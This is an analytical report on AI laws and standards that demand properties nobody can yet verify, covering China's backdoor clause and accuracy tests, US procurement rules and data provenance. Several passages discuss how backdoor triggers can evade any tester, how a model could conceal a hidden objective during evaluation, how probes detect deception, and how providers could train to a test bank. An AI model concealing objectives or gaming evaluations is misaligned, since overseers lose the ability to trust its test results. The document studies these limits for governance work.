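# Laws that require AI models to have properties no one can yet verify

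## What it means to require a property that cannot be checked

Laws and technical standards increasingly require artificial intelligence (AI) models to have certain properties. Depending on the place, a model may have to give accurate answers, learn only from lawfully obtained data, treat groups of people without bias, produce output that people can recognise as machine-made, or be free of dangerous behaviour. Verifying such a property means showing that a model has it by a method that someone other than the developer could repeat. No one has such a method for several of the properties now in the rules of China, the European Union and some US states.

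The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. Providers are the organisations that develop AI systems or put them on the market. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the user's message. If a provider reports that it found no backdoors, it is unclear how anyone else could tell whether that is true.

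Under the assessment methods in the standard's appendix, reviewers check this clause by reading the provider's technical plans and training records. The model passes on this point if those documents show that the provider has a way of detecting and handling backdoors and kept records of doing so. Reviewers never search the model for a backdoor, so a provider with a poor detector and complete records passes as easily as one with an excellent detector. Both meet the clause's literal requirement, which is to inspect the model for backdoors rather than to ensure that it has none.

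### Kinds of rule

That distinction applies throughout AI regulation. An outcome rule requires the model or its output to have a property. The Chinese standard also contains an outcome rule, which requires at least 90 percent of what a model generates to be free of 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert state power to copyright infringement. A process rule requires steps, whatever their result. The backdoor clause and the duty to filter all training data before use are both process rules. A disclosure rule requires a provider to publish information or hand it over. For example, Chinese providers must state the limitations of their service where users can easily see them.

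Outcome rules usually need a proxy test, a measurable stand-in for the property the rule requires. For the 90 percent rule, reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, ask the model each one, and count the answers that contain none of the listed risks. This test covers only answers to questions from the bank, although the rule applies to everything the model generates.

Drafters who suspect that a requirement cannot be met often add a feasibility qualifier, such as "as far as technically feasible", which limits the duty to what can be done. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) paraphrases one duty in the EU's AI Act as requiring datasets "reasonably free from errors". The word "reasonably" means that a dataset with errors may still comply, and any dispute will be about how many errors a reasonable provider would leave in.

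### Five reasons why nobody can check

A property may be unverifiable because the concept has no agreed definition, because no measuring method exists, because the method needs more data than anyone has, because the checker lacks access to the model or its data, or because the claim is that something is absent. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" without defining the phrase. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that the data for a tool that screens job applicants could represent the general population, the labour force in the occupation, the people who actually apply, or the qualified people among them. A dataset that represents one of these groups well may represent the others badly. Bias also lacks a clear definition,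 since different detection methods serve incompatible fairness measures and the regulations give no guidance on which to use.

In other cases the question is clear, but no one yet has the tools to answer it. For example, a court in a copyright case might well want to know whether a particular photograph in the training data contributed to a particular generated image. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reported that researchers could trace such influences in small models but had barely begun to do so in large ones.

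Rare harms are a different case because the method for measuring them is simple. Testers give the model many prompts and count the harmful answers, but they may need more prompts than they can run. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful answers can show if 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run. For a harm rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 harmless answers cannot halve the odds that the model has that harm rate rather than one half as high. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

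Sometimes a company cannot verify a property because it lacks access to the model, more than because the science is missing. Bill Marino, a doctoral student at Cambridge, described a "closed-box conundrum" in a 2024 blog post on the AI Act. A company builds a high-risk system on another firm's model, which it can reach only over the internet. The Act makes the company responsible for the system's accuracy and for the quality of the data behind it, yet the company can see neither the model's inner workings nor its training data. The supplier may volunteer the information, but the company cannot confirm it. Marino saw promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a supplier prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. In 2026, Marino and Lane still considered such remote checking an open problem, with several methods under development.

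The backdoor clause is mainly an absence claim. Triggering a backdoor proves that a model has one, but no number of normal answers can rule out a trigger that nobody has found. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain capability, or put bounds on its bias and robustness, but they object to using the same tests as proof that it has no hidden objective.

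These reasons can pile up. A reviewer who applies the Chinese backdoor clause faces an absence claim, and also works from the provider's records.

### Hard to measure is not the same as undefined

Of the five, only the lack of a definition cannot be solved by better engineering. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations has a definite rate even if nobody has measured it, and someone with enough money, enough access or a better test might measure it.

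A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones is often more useful than a larger set of questions. In Kaur's example, which uses invented figures, a skilled attack succeeds nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one. On a fixed list of prompts, the unsafe model fails on one prompt in a thousand and the safe model on one in two thousand. A single failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean answers to prompts on the list. If the attack succeeded nine times in ten on both models, its failure would be no evidence of safety.

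Deception is an example of a property that researchers can measure in a laboratory but regulators cannot verify. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The researchers needed the model's weights and activations to run the probes, and independent verifiers do not get those under today's rules. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap by themselves. The obstacles are limited access and immature technique, and both can change.

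A legislature, standards body or court has to define "representative" by choosing the population the data should represent, because no probe can settle that. Once they have chosen, much of the checking is counting, provided the data record the relevant traits. An undefined property may therefore be quicker to make checkable than a well-defined but very rare one, if someone with authority is willing to define it.

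### What a clean sample proves

Many checks consist of drawing a sample and finding nothing wrong with it. How much that proves is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all items break a rule, and a checker draws *n* of them at random. The chance that every one of the *n* is clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest violation rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 percent:

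(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a random sample of *n* items contains no violations, the true violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The bound comes from setting the probability of a clean sample, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05, where *p* is the violation rate. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

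Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has long used it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators expect drug companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, because their absence from the trial does not show that the drug never causes them.

The bound can be applied to two sample sizes in the Chinese standard. To check training data that a provider has collected itself, reviewers pick 100 items and must find none that the owners had expressly said must not be collected. With *n* = 100 the bound is 3/100, so a sample could pass even if almost 3 percent of the collection were forbidden material. In a collection of a billion items, that would be nearly 30 million.

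The other figure is 2,000, the smallest permitted size for the bank of test questions. If a model answered 2,000 randomly chosen questions without a single violation, the bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. That is twenty times tighter, and it would still allow up to 15,000 bad answers a day from a service that handles ten million questions. (The standard does not ask for a clean sheet. With a pass mark of 90 percent, a model can fail 100 questions out of 1,000 and comply.)

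The rule also determines how large a test must be. Showing that violations are rarer than 1 percent takes about 300 items with no violations (Kaur's exact figure is 299), so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million takes three million. The bound holds only if the sample contains no violations, and a single violation raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7.

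All of this assumes that the items are a random sample of what the rule covers, which is often false. The 2,000 questions, for example, are not a random sample, because the standard requires at least 50 for each of the most serious risks and at least 20 for each of the others. This is a sensible way to cover a list of risks, but it produces a mixture quite unlike the questions the public sends. A clean result would therefore put a bound on failures only for questions like those in the bank. If many of the questions are rewordings of each other, the effective *n* is also smaller.

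*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data in which snow is rare, then sold to a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If snow appears in one test drive out of 10,000, then 2,000 random drives have about an 82 percent chance of including no snow. The 3/*n* bound is still correct for driving conditions like those in the test, but it is useless for the customer in the snow. By the same rule of three, the makers would need about 30,000 drives to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one snowy drive.

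A backdoor trigger may be something testers would never think of. Srivastava proves that if triggers are scattered at random among the possible inputs, a tester can have little chance of finding one, even by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The chance is at most the number of questions multiplied by the triggers' share of all inputs. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone could also build a trigger that no tester could detect in any practical amount of time without a secret key. These are worst cases, and real backdoors may be less well hidden, but the results mean that no one can promise in general that enough questioning will find a backdoor.

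### What experts could check in 2023

Shen and colleagues made an early attempt to work out which actual requirements experts could check. They took two checklists that governments use when buying AI: Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making and *AI Procurement in a Box*, a set of World Economic Forum guidelines that drew on more than 200 people and was piloted in the United Kingdom and Brazil. They sorted the technical items under seven headings, and under each they separated what experts already knew how to do from what needed new AI research and what needed help from law, social science or other disciplines. All seven headings had entries of all three sorts. Here are six of them.

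| Subject of the requirement | What experts could do in 2023 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Measure how far the people labelling the data agree; measure imbalance between known groups | A way to tell what a given level of disagreement means for the finished system |
| Monitoring in use | Raise an alarm when a chosen measure drifts or crosses a threshold | Early signs of subtle harm while the chosen measure still looks good |
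| Explaining one decision | Find the nearest input that would have led to a different decision | Agreement on what counts as near, and on what makes an explanation "meaningful" |
| Objectives | Split a task such as driving into parts and test each part | A measure of whether a technical objective matches the policy goal |
| Privacy | Train some models with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any one person | A way to stop generative models from reproducing their training data |
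| Human oversight | Flag uncertain cases for a person to look at | Ways to keep a person in control when decisions must be fast |

An earlier version of *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* concluded that "we only have some of the tools". The later version states that "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." That is a little too strong, because an uncheckable duty may still make a careful company more careful, or give a court a standard to apply after an accident. But it offers no protection against a careless provider that is confident nobody will find out.

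The study also assumed that there would always be enough qualified experts to do the checking. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) re-examined the same two documents without that assumption. The technical items need an AI expert, much as a flight safety checklist needs a pilot, and governments do not have enough AI experts. An official without the training may accept what the vendor says about, for instance, tests for bias.

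Since then the research has advanced further than the practice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the verification of training data, the verification of model properties and outside access to models among the unsolved problems. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) broke the Act's requirements into smaller ones and matched them to concrete checks, though they noted that such mappings remained limited. Kaur's formulas let a laboratory calculate, before it runs a test, what it could claim from a clean result. Such advances make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though they do not make rare harms measurable.

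Government buyers have seen much less change. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed FactSheets, forms with 23 open questions that vendors fill in for US state and local governments. In 21 of them, the vendor reported no performance results. On training data, 22 got the lowest possible score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so no buyer could repeat them. Vendors have reason to be guarded because the forms are voluntary and many are public, and a binding duty might draw out more. Still, vendors could have supplied most of the missing information with the science available in 2023.

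Binding duties to evaluate a model remain rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions it covered. Only two of the binding provisions, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act, impose an evaluation mechanism on the model's developer. The most common arrangement is for developers to assess themselves.

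### Four things that can happen next

A rule that demands a property no one can yet verify can lead to better tests. Some legislators intend this and write technology-forcing rules, which demand what current technology cannot deliver so that someone will develop it. Evidence of this effect would be a test that appeared after the rule, that outsiders can repeat, and that developers would probably not have built otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because researchers and companies have their own reasons to build tests.

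Regulators can also accept documents or proxies as proof. The Chinese backdoor clause works this way on paper. Critics call the result "paper compliance" because the provider meets the rule through files and procedures, without evidence that the model has the required property. A proxy can still be useful. The 1,000-question test, for example, would catch a model that freely gives forbidden answers. But people may come to treat passing the test as having the property, and providers may then train their models to the question bank.

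A third possibility is that lawmakers soften, delay or repeal the rule. Seth and Sankarapu give California as an example. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included third-party safety determinations and a means of shutting models down. SB 53, which replaced it, still addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a retreat that widened the gap between what the law presumes about a model and what anyone can check. One could also see it as a legislature giving up a demand that nobody knew how to enforce, in which case the loss depends on whether third parties could have made those determinations.

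When a law requires a property that no one can check, enforcement may depend on the regulator's discretion. A Chinese standard requires providers that train on foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. Under its appendix, reviewers need only check that the proportion is reasonable. Two providers with the same mixture could therefore receive different verdicts, and neither could cite a required ratio to contest its verdict.

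## Truthful output: China's accuracy rules

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content for the Chinese public. One clause required the content to be "true and accurate". The final rules, issued three months later, required only that providers take measures to improve accuracy. Under later standards, reviewers check those measures by reading the provider's documents.

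### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published a full translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 required output to be true. Article 7 made providers responsible for the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Under Article 15, a provider that learned of output that broke the rules had three months to stop the model from producing it again, by retraining or similar methods. A user who reported a wrong date in a chatbot's answer could in principle have started that three-month period.

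Critics objected to both the idea of the duty and its practicality. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, Kimball Chen pointed out that language models learn patterns from text that contains falsehoods as well as facts. Chen also found the duty undefined, because the draft left unclear whether an answer was "true" if every sentence was correct but an omission made it misleading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that the demand made sense for language models but not for generated images.

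Chinese lawyers made similar complaints, and China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* includes several of them. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, thought it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. Zan Lingxiao, of a district prosecutor's office, wanted the law to punish people who use AI to spread misinformation and to drop the requirement that data and output be true. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reported that companies and practising lawyers also doubted that anyone could guarantee the authenticity of data taken from the open internet or generated by other models. It added that a small firm building on an open-source model often cannot find out what data the model was trained on.

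Fang Binxing, an engineer known as the father of China's internet firewall, did not want looser rules. He warned that AI services could manipulate their users and so threaten the state. Requiring accurate output would not rule this out, because a model can manipulate people with true statements.

The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023. It differs from the draft on almost every point related to truth.

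| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, according to the type of service |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy | Provider takes "effective measures" to increase them |
| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | "Fake and harmful information" |
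| Correcting the model | Within three months, for any output that breaks the rules | Promptly, for illegal content |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,450 to $14,500) in serious cases | None |

The first two changes turned an outcome rule into a process rule. A provider whose chatbot makes mistakes can now comply if it is working to reduce them. The word "effective" still implies that the provider's measures must reduce errors, but the text sets neither a baseline for measuring the reduction nor a minimum amount.

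The draft banned any false statement, but the final text bans false statements only if they are also harmful. If a chatbot gives the wrong dates for a dynasty, the error is therefore not illegal content, and the duty to correct illegal content does not apply.

The objectors got most of what they wanted on accuracy, but their objections may not have been the main reason for the changes. The internet regulator issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which Sun and Zeng describe as responsible for promoting AI. The final text also adds articles encouraging innovation and exempts research not offered to the public.

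### How the standards made the duty testable

The term "effective measures" does not specify how much an engineer must do. In February 2024 a cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China released TC260-003, a technical document that set out what providers should check before they register a service with the authorities. It introduced the 31 risks, the bank of at least 2,000 questions and the 90 percent pass mark for the "qualified rate", the standards' term for the share of clean answers.

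Most of this became part of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that also contains the backdoor clause. Its number is GB/T 45654-2025, where "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. But this one is meant for use in registering and testing services, so a provider that ignores it takes a risk.

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, and these minimums determine the fewest questions each group must contribute to the bank.

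| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; spreading false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy | 140 |
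| Failures in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that cannot help the user | 40 |

These add up to 1,130. The provider may spread the other 870 questions over the risks as it likes.

Under Appendix B.2.2.2, reviewers run the 1,000-question test twice. They judge the answers by hand the first time and with software the second, using either a keyword search or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories). The model being tested must reach the pass mark both times. TC260-003 had specified three runs, with separate ones for keywords and classifiers.

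A model could score well by refusing to answer anything, since a refusal contains none of the listed risks, so a further test measures how often it refuses. Reviewers ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and geography. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The test does not require the answers to be right.

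Accuracy has its own clause, 5.2(b), with the same wording as in 2024. Providers must use technical measures to make output respond better to what the user meant, bring it closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and reduce errors. Reviewers check that the provider's internal rules mention accuracy and that its technical plans include measures to improve it. They don't question the model for this clause, and no minimum accuracy rate is set.

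If a provider connects its chatbot to a search engine so that it can look up facts, the plans contain a technical measure to improve accuracy. The provider then meets this requirement whether errors fell by half or not at all. The clause also drops the word "effective", which the Interim Measures had used.

### What 900 out of 1,000 shows

Take a model that passes on exactly 900 of 1,000 questions. The rule of three does not apply here, because the sample contains failures. The usual margin of error for a proportion does:

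1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The model's rate on questions like those in the bank is therefore between about 88.1 and 91.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A model that scores exactly at the pass mark may well have a true rate slightly below it, and one with a true rate of 89 percent would still score 900 or more about one time in six. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the margin of error for the bank as a whole shrinks to about 1.3 points. This is a reasonable design for checking a 90 percent threshold.

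The test is close to useless as a measure of truthfulness, mainly because so few of its questions have to concern falsehood. Only two of the 31 risks do: false and harmful information, with at least 50 questions, and grossly inaccurate content, with at least 20. A bank of 2,000 questions could contain as few as 70 about falsehood, and a random sample of 1,000 would then include about 35 of them. A model that failed only those 35 would score 96.5 percent.

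The second of those risks, gross inaccuracy, also applies only when a model serves a field with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling or finance. If an ordinary chatbot says the Ming dynasty fell in 1654 instead of 1644, its answer still counts as qualified, because the error is not one of the 31 risks.

Some true answers would fail because the first group of risks includes harm to the national image. An accurate account of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could well count as such harm, so a more truthful model may get a lower score on questions like this.

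The software run is even less suited to detecting errors. A keyword list can find a forbidden name, but a sentence with the wrong date for the Ming dynasty differs from the correct one by only a digit. To catch the error, a classifier would need the correct date. This limitation doesn't matter in a test for forbidden content, because a word or theme is often a good clue there.

Each provider builds its own bank of test questions and must update it at least once a month, so two providers that both report 93 percent have probably tested their models on different questions. The standard requires the bank to be "representative", meaning that every risk has its minimum number of questions, but a provider could meet those minimums with easy ones. The rules for building the bank also don't forbid a provider to train its model on the same questions, and elsewhere the standard suggests using a bank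 of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. That is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes a high score on familiar questions less informative.

Measuring clause 5.2(b) directly, by checking answers against scientific knowledge and mainstream perception, would help with most everyday questions, because what scientists generally accept is the best guide to the truth that a tester has. But when the mainstream is wrong, this test penalizes correct answers. Until the 1980s most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, so a model that correctly blamed bacteria would have been marked down. The test is also less reliable where a government shapes what people hear about a subject, because the mainstream view is then partly the government's own.

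### Tests that measure facts

Better tests of factual accuracy exist. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one agreed answer each. A second model compares each reply with that answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The question writers favoured questions that OpenAI's models had got wrong, so early scores were low. GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, answered 38 percent correctly, and GPT-4.5 reached 62.5 percent in February 2025.

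The third mark, for questions not attempted, matters when comparing models. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model did slightly better by share of correct answers, but it made almost three times as many false statements. A law requiring accuracy would have to specify which of these rates counts.

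The Chinese standard tends to favour the older model's behaviour. It requires models to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or designed to draw out illegal content. If admitting ignorance counts as refusing, a model that does so on more than 5% of the questions it should answer would fail.

In November 2024, researchers at Alibaba published Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of the same type for Chinese models. It has 3,000 short questions on Chinese culture, natural science, engineering and other fields. Of the models they tested, only OpenAI's o1-preview (63.8 percent) and Doubao-pro-32k (61.9 percent), from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored above 60 percent. The questions and answers are public, so outsiders can repeat the test, but a developer could also train on them.

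Such benchmarks use questions with a single short answer that does not change over time, which leaves out most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, summaries and explanations. Chen's problem of misleading omissions does not arise in such short answers.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) goes further and argues that accuracy is not a property of a language model as a whole. EFF accepts that a single statement can be accurate or inaccurate, and that one can score a medical classifier against known diagnoses, but it finds no clear way to extend the idea to everything a language model does. EFF was responding to a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission had proposed on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026).

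EFF is right that a model has no accuracy rate until someone specifies the questions. A regulator could close this gap by choosing a definition, as with "representative" data. For example, it could measure accuracy by the share of false statements in a model's answers to a sample of real users' medical questions, with doctors as judges. This would be expensive, open to dispute and limited to medicine, but it would produce a number that others could check.

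### Did the rules lead to new tests?

In the DigiChina collection, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the draft's duty on data was more likely to leave Chinese developers struggling to gather enough data than to force them to build much better filters and so give them an advantage over foreign rivals. The duty never came into force in that form, so neither prediction was properly tested.

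The rules that came into force led to some test-building. A provider that follows the standard has to write 2,000 questions on the listed risks and at least 1,000 more on refusals, assemble at least 10,000 keywords, and keep all of it up to date. Companies had begun preparing before the rules took effect. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, noted in April 2023 that the security company QiAnXin was exploring products to help AI providers meet the requirements. Sun and Zeng report that a research institute under the industry ministry introduced China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI while the draft rules were still awaiting revision. More than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime, had written the standards. Sun and Zeng present this partly as an attempt by the large companies to influence the regulators, so it is weak evidence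 that the draft rules caused the standards.

There is much less to point to for factual accuracy. Chinese SimpleQA follows an American benchmark that no Chinese law required. It appeared five months before the Standardization Administration issued the national standard, which Alibaba's cloud division helped draft. The drafters could have included such a factuality test, or at least required providers to report a score, but they kept the 2024 clause word for word. Perhaps the benchmark came too late, since a public draft of the standard was out by May 2024. A simpler explanation is that the process rule gave nobody a reason to want a test, since a provider can comply without knowing its error rate.

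### Filing and enforcement

Under the Interim Measures, the provider of a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must have the service's security assessed and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. TC260-003 describes the assessment report that goes with the filing. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It marks each clause as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches supporting material. For a self-assessment, the provider's legal representative and the people responsible for the overall assessment and its legal part must all sign the report.

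These signatures make named people answerable for the report, which may be more useful than testing the model with another thousand questions, but they don't enable anyone else to repeat the result. A provider may also admit that it fails a clause, describe its progress and set out a plan to comply later. The report's overall conclusion is then that the provider "partially" meets the requirements, and TC260-003 does not specify what the authorities should do with such a report.

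The authorities can look beyond the report, because the Interim Measures oblige providers to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. Chinese inspectors can therefore demand access that outside evaluators elsewhere often lack. They could use it to measure how often a model is wrong, but no rule sets a maximum error rate. For a breach that no other law covers, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

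It was uncertain from the start whether regulators had the skills to use these powers. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted in 2023 that a regulator with a background in controlling content was equipped to evaluate algorithms. Toner's former centre at Georgetown said in a note to its May 2026 translation of the Standardization Administration of China's national standard that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions were, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

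### The American demand for "truth-seeking" models

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) restricts US federal agencies to buying language models developed according to two principles. One is ideological neutrality. The other, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

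As written, the order's requirement is an outcome rule like the one China dropped in 2023, but it is better thought out in one respect because it gives a model credit for expressing uncertainty. The order also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, to allow for "technical limitations" in its compliance guidance.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, its system or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report output that violates the principles. A general email inbox is enough for reporting. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for test results, including scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, but OMB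 sets no pass mark. The summary document often includes some benchmark scores, but the vendor chooses which.

The American rule requires less testing than the Chinese standard, which has reviewers question the model on some subjects, but its penalty is heavier. The executive order requires new contracts to charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time.

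Federal buyers spent much of 2026 writing the principles into their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, wrote its own AI contract clause. Technology companies still objected to the clause's "unbiased AI principles", among other things, according to an August report (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency's contract language took effect on October 19, after changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued guidance to its buyers the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

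Enforcement has been slower. Some time after the OMB guidance, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that the administration had not yet acted on the harsh consequences it had promised for models that are not truth-seeking. Without an agreed test, an agency would have to build its case from individual bad answers. OMB reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct a problem, so a vendor could probably keep its contract by correcting each false answer that users reported, no matter how many others its model went on to produce.

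## Lawful provenance of training data

Lawful provenance means where training data came from and on what legal basis the developer obtained it. An inspector can't verify this by asking a chatbot questions and checking its answers, as they could to test its accuracy. Whether a developer may train on a text depends on facts outside the text, and the trained model contains no record of those facts.

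A developer with a licence from the publisher may train on a newspaper article. In the EU, a developer without a licence may also copy the article for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the publisher has reserved its rights. If the publisher reserved them in March, copies collected without a licence in February and April could differ in legal status even though their text is identical.

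In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) considers this opt-out system a fair compromise between letting developers mine whatever they like and making them get a licence for each work. But Biga thinks it is fair only if there are clear criteria for a valid opt-out, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable notices. Without them, even a developer acting in good faith may not know whether its copy is lawful. In the United States, the answer often depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Thirteen authors suing Meta argued that judges had already disagreed about how it applies to training, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

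Each batch of training text slightly changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights contain no list of sources. A pirated copy of a novel changes them in the same way as a licensed copy, so a test on the model can show at most that the developer used the novel. Finding out whether the developer had a license still requires someone to look for the contract.

### China: samples of the provider's records

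China's 2023 Interim Measures require providers to use data from lawful sources. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, from the Standardization Administration of China, turns this largely into a duty to keep records, and the records required depend on the type of source.

| Source | What the provider needs | What reviewers sample |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | Compliance with the licence, or separate authorisation | At least 10 percent of the datasets |
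| Data the provider collected itself | Collection records, and no data whose owners expressly forbade collection | At least 1,000 items for records such as time and source; 100 of those for forbidden data |
| Purchased data | A valid contract, the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety, and a review of both the data and the supplier's evidence | At least 10 percent of transactions |
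| Users' input | Records of the users' authorisation | At least 10 percent of the input, or 1,000 items |

Every sampled item must pass. But even if all 100 do, by the rule of three (95% confidence) a corpus of a billion documents could still contain nearly 30 million forbidden ones. If all 1,000 sampled collection records pass, about 3 million documents could still be of unknown origin.

A sample of 100 documents will usually miss a breach that is small enough. If 1 percent of the corpus is forbidden, the chance that the sample contains no forbidden documents is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Suppose the provider has added 500,000 books it had no right to collect. They make up 0.05 percent of the billion documents, and the sample would miss them all about 95 percent of the time. Books are long, so they could still supply a much larger share of the words.

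Sampling a tenth of the datasets has a similar weakness. If one of a provider's 50 open-source datasets breaks its licence, reviewers who pick five will miss it nine times out of ten, even if that dataset holds most of the data.

The standard's main example of forbidden data is a web page disallowed under the robots exclusion protocol. Under this protocol, a website's operator posts a file listing the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not access. But the operator may not own the copyright to the site's content, so a pirate site that allows crawlers would pass this part of the check.

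A separate clause forbids infringing other people's intellectual property. To assess it, reviewers read the provider's policy, interview the person responsible for intellectual property, put test questions to the service and look for a complaints channel. They examine the training data in a separate content check, where they read at least 4,000 items of each type of data and require 96 percent to be free of 29 listed risks, including infringement. A reader can recognise a chapter of a famous novel but can't tell from the text whether the provider had a licence for it.

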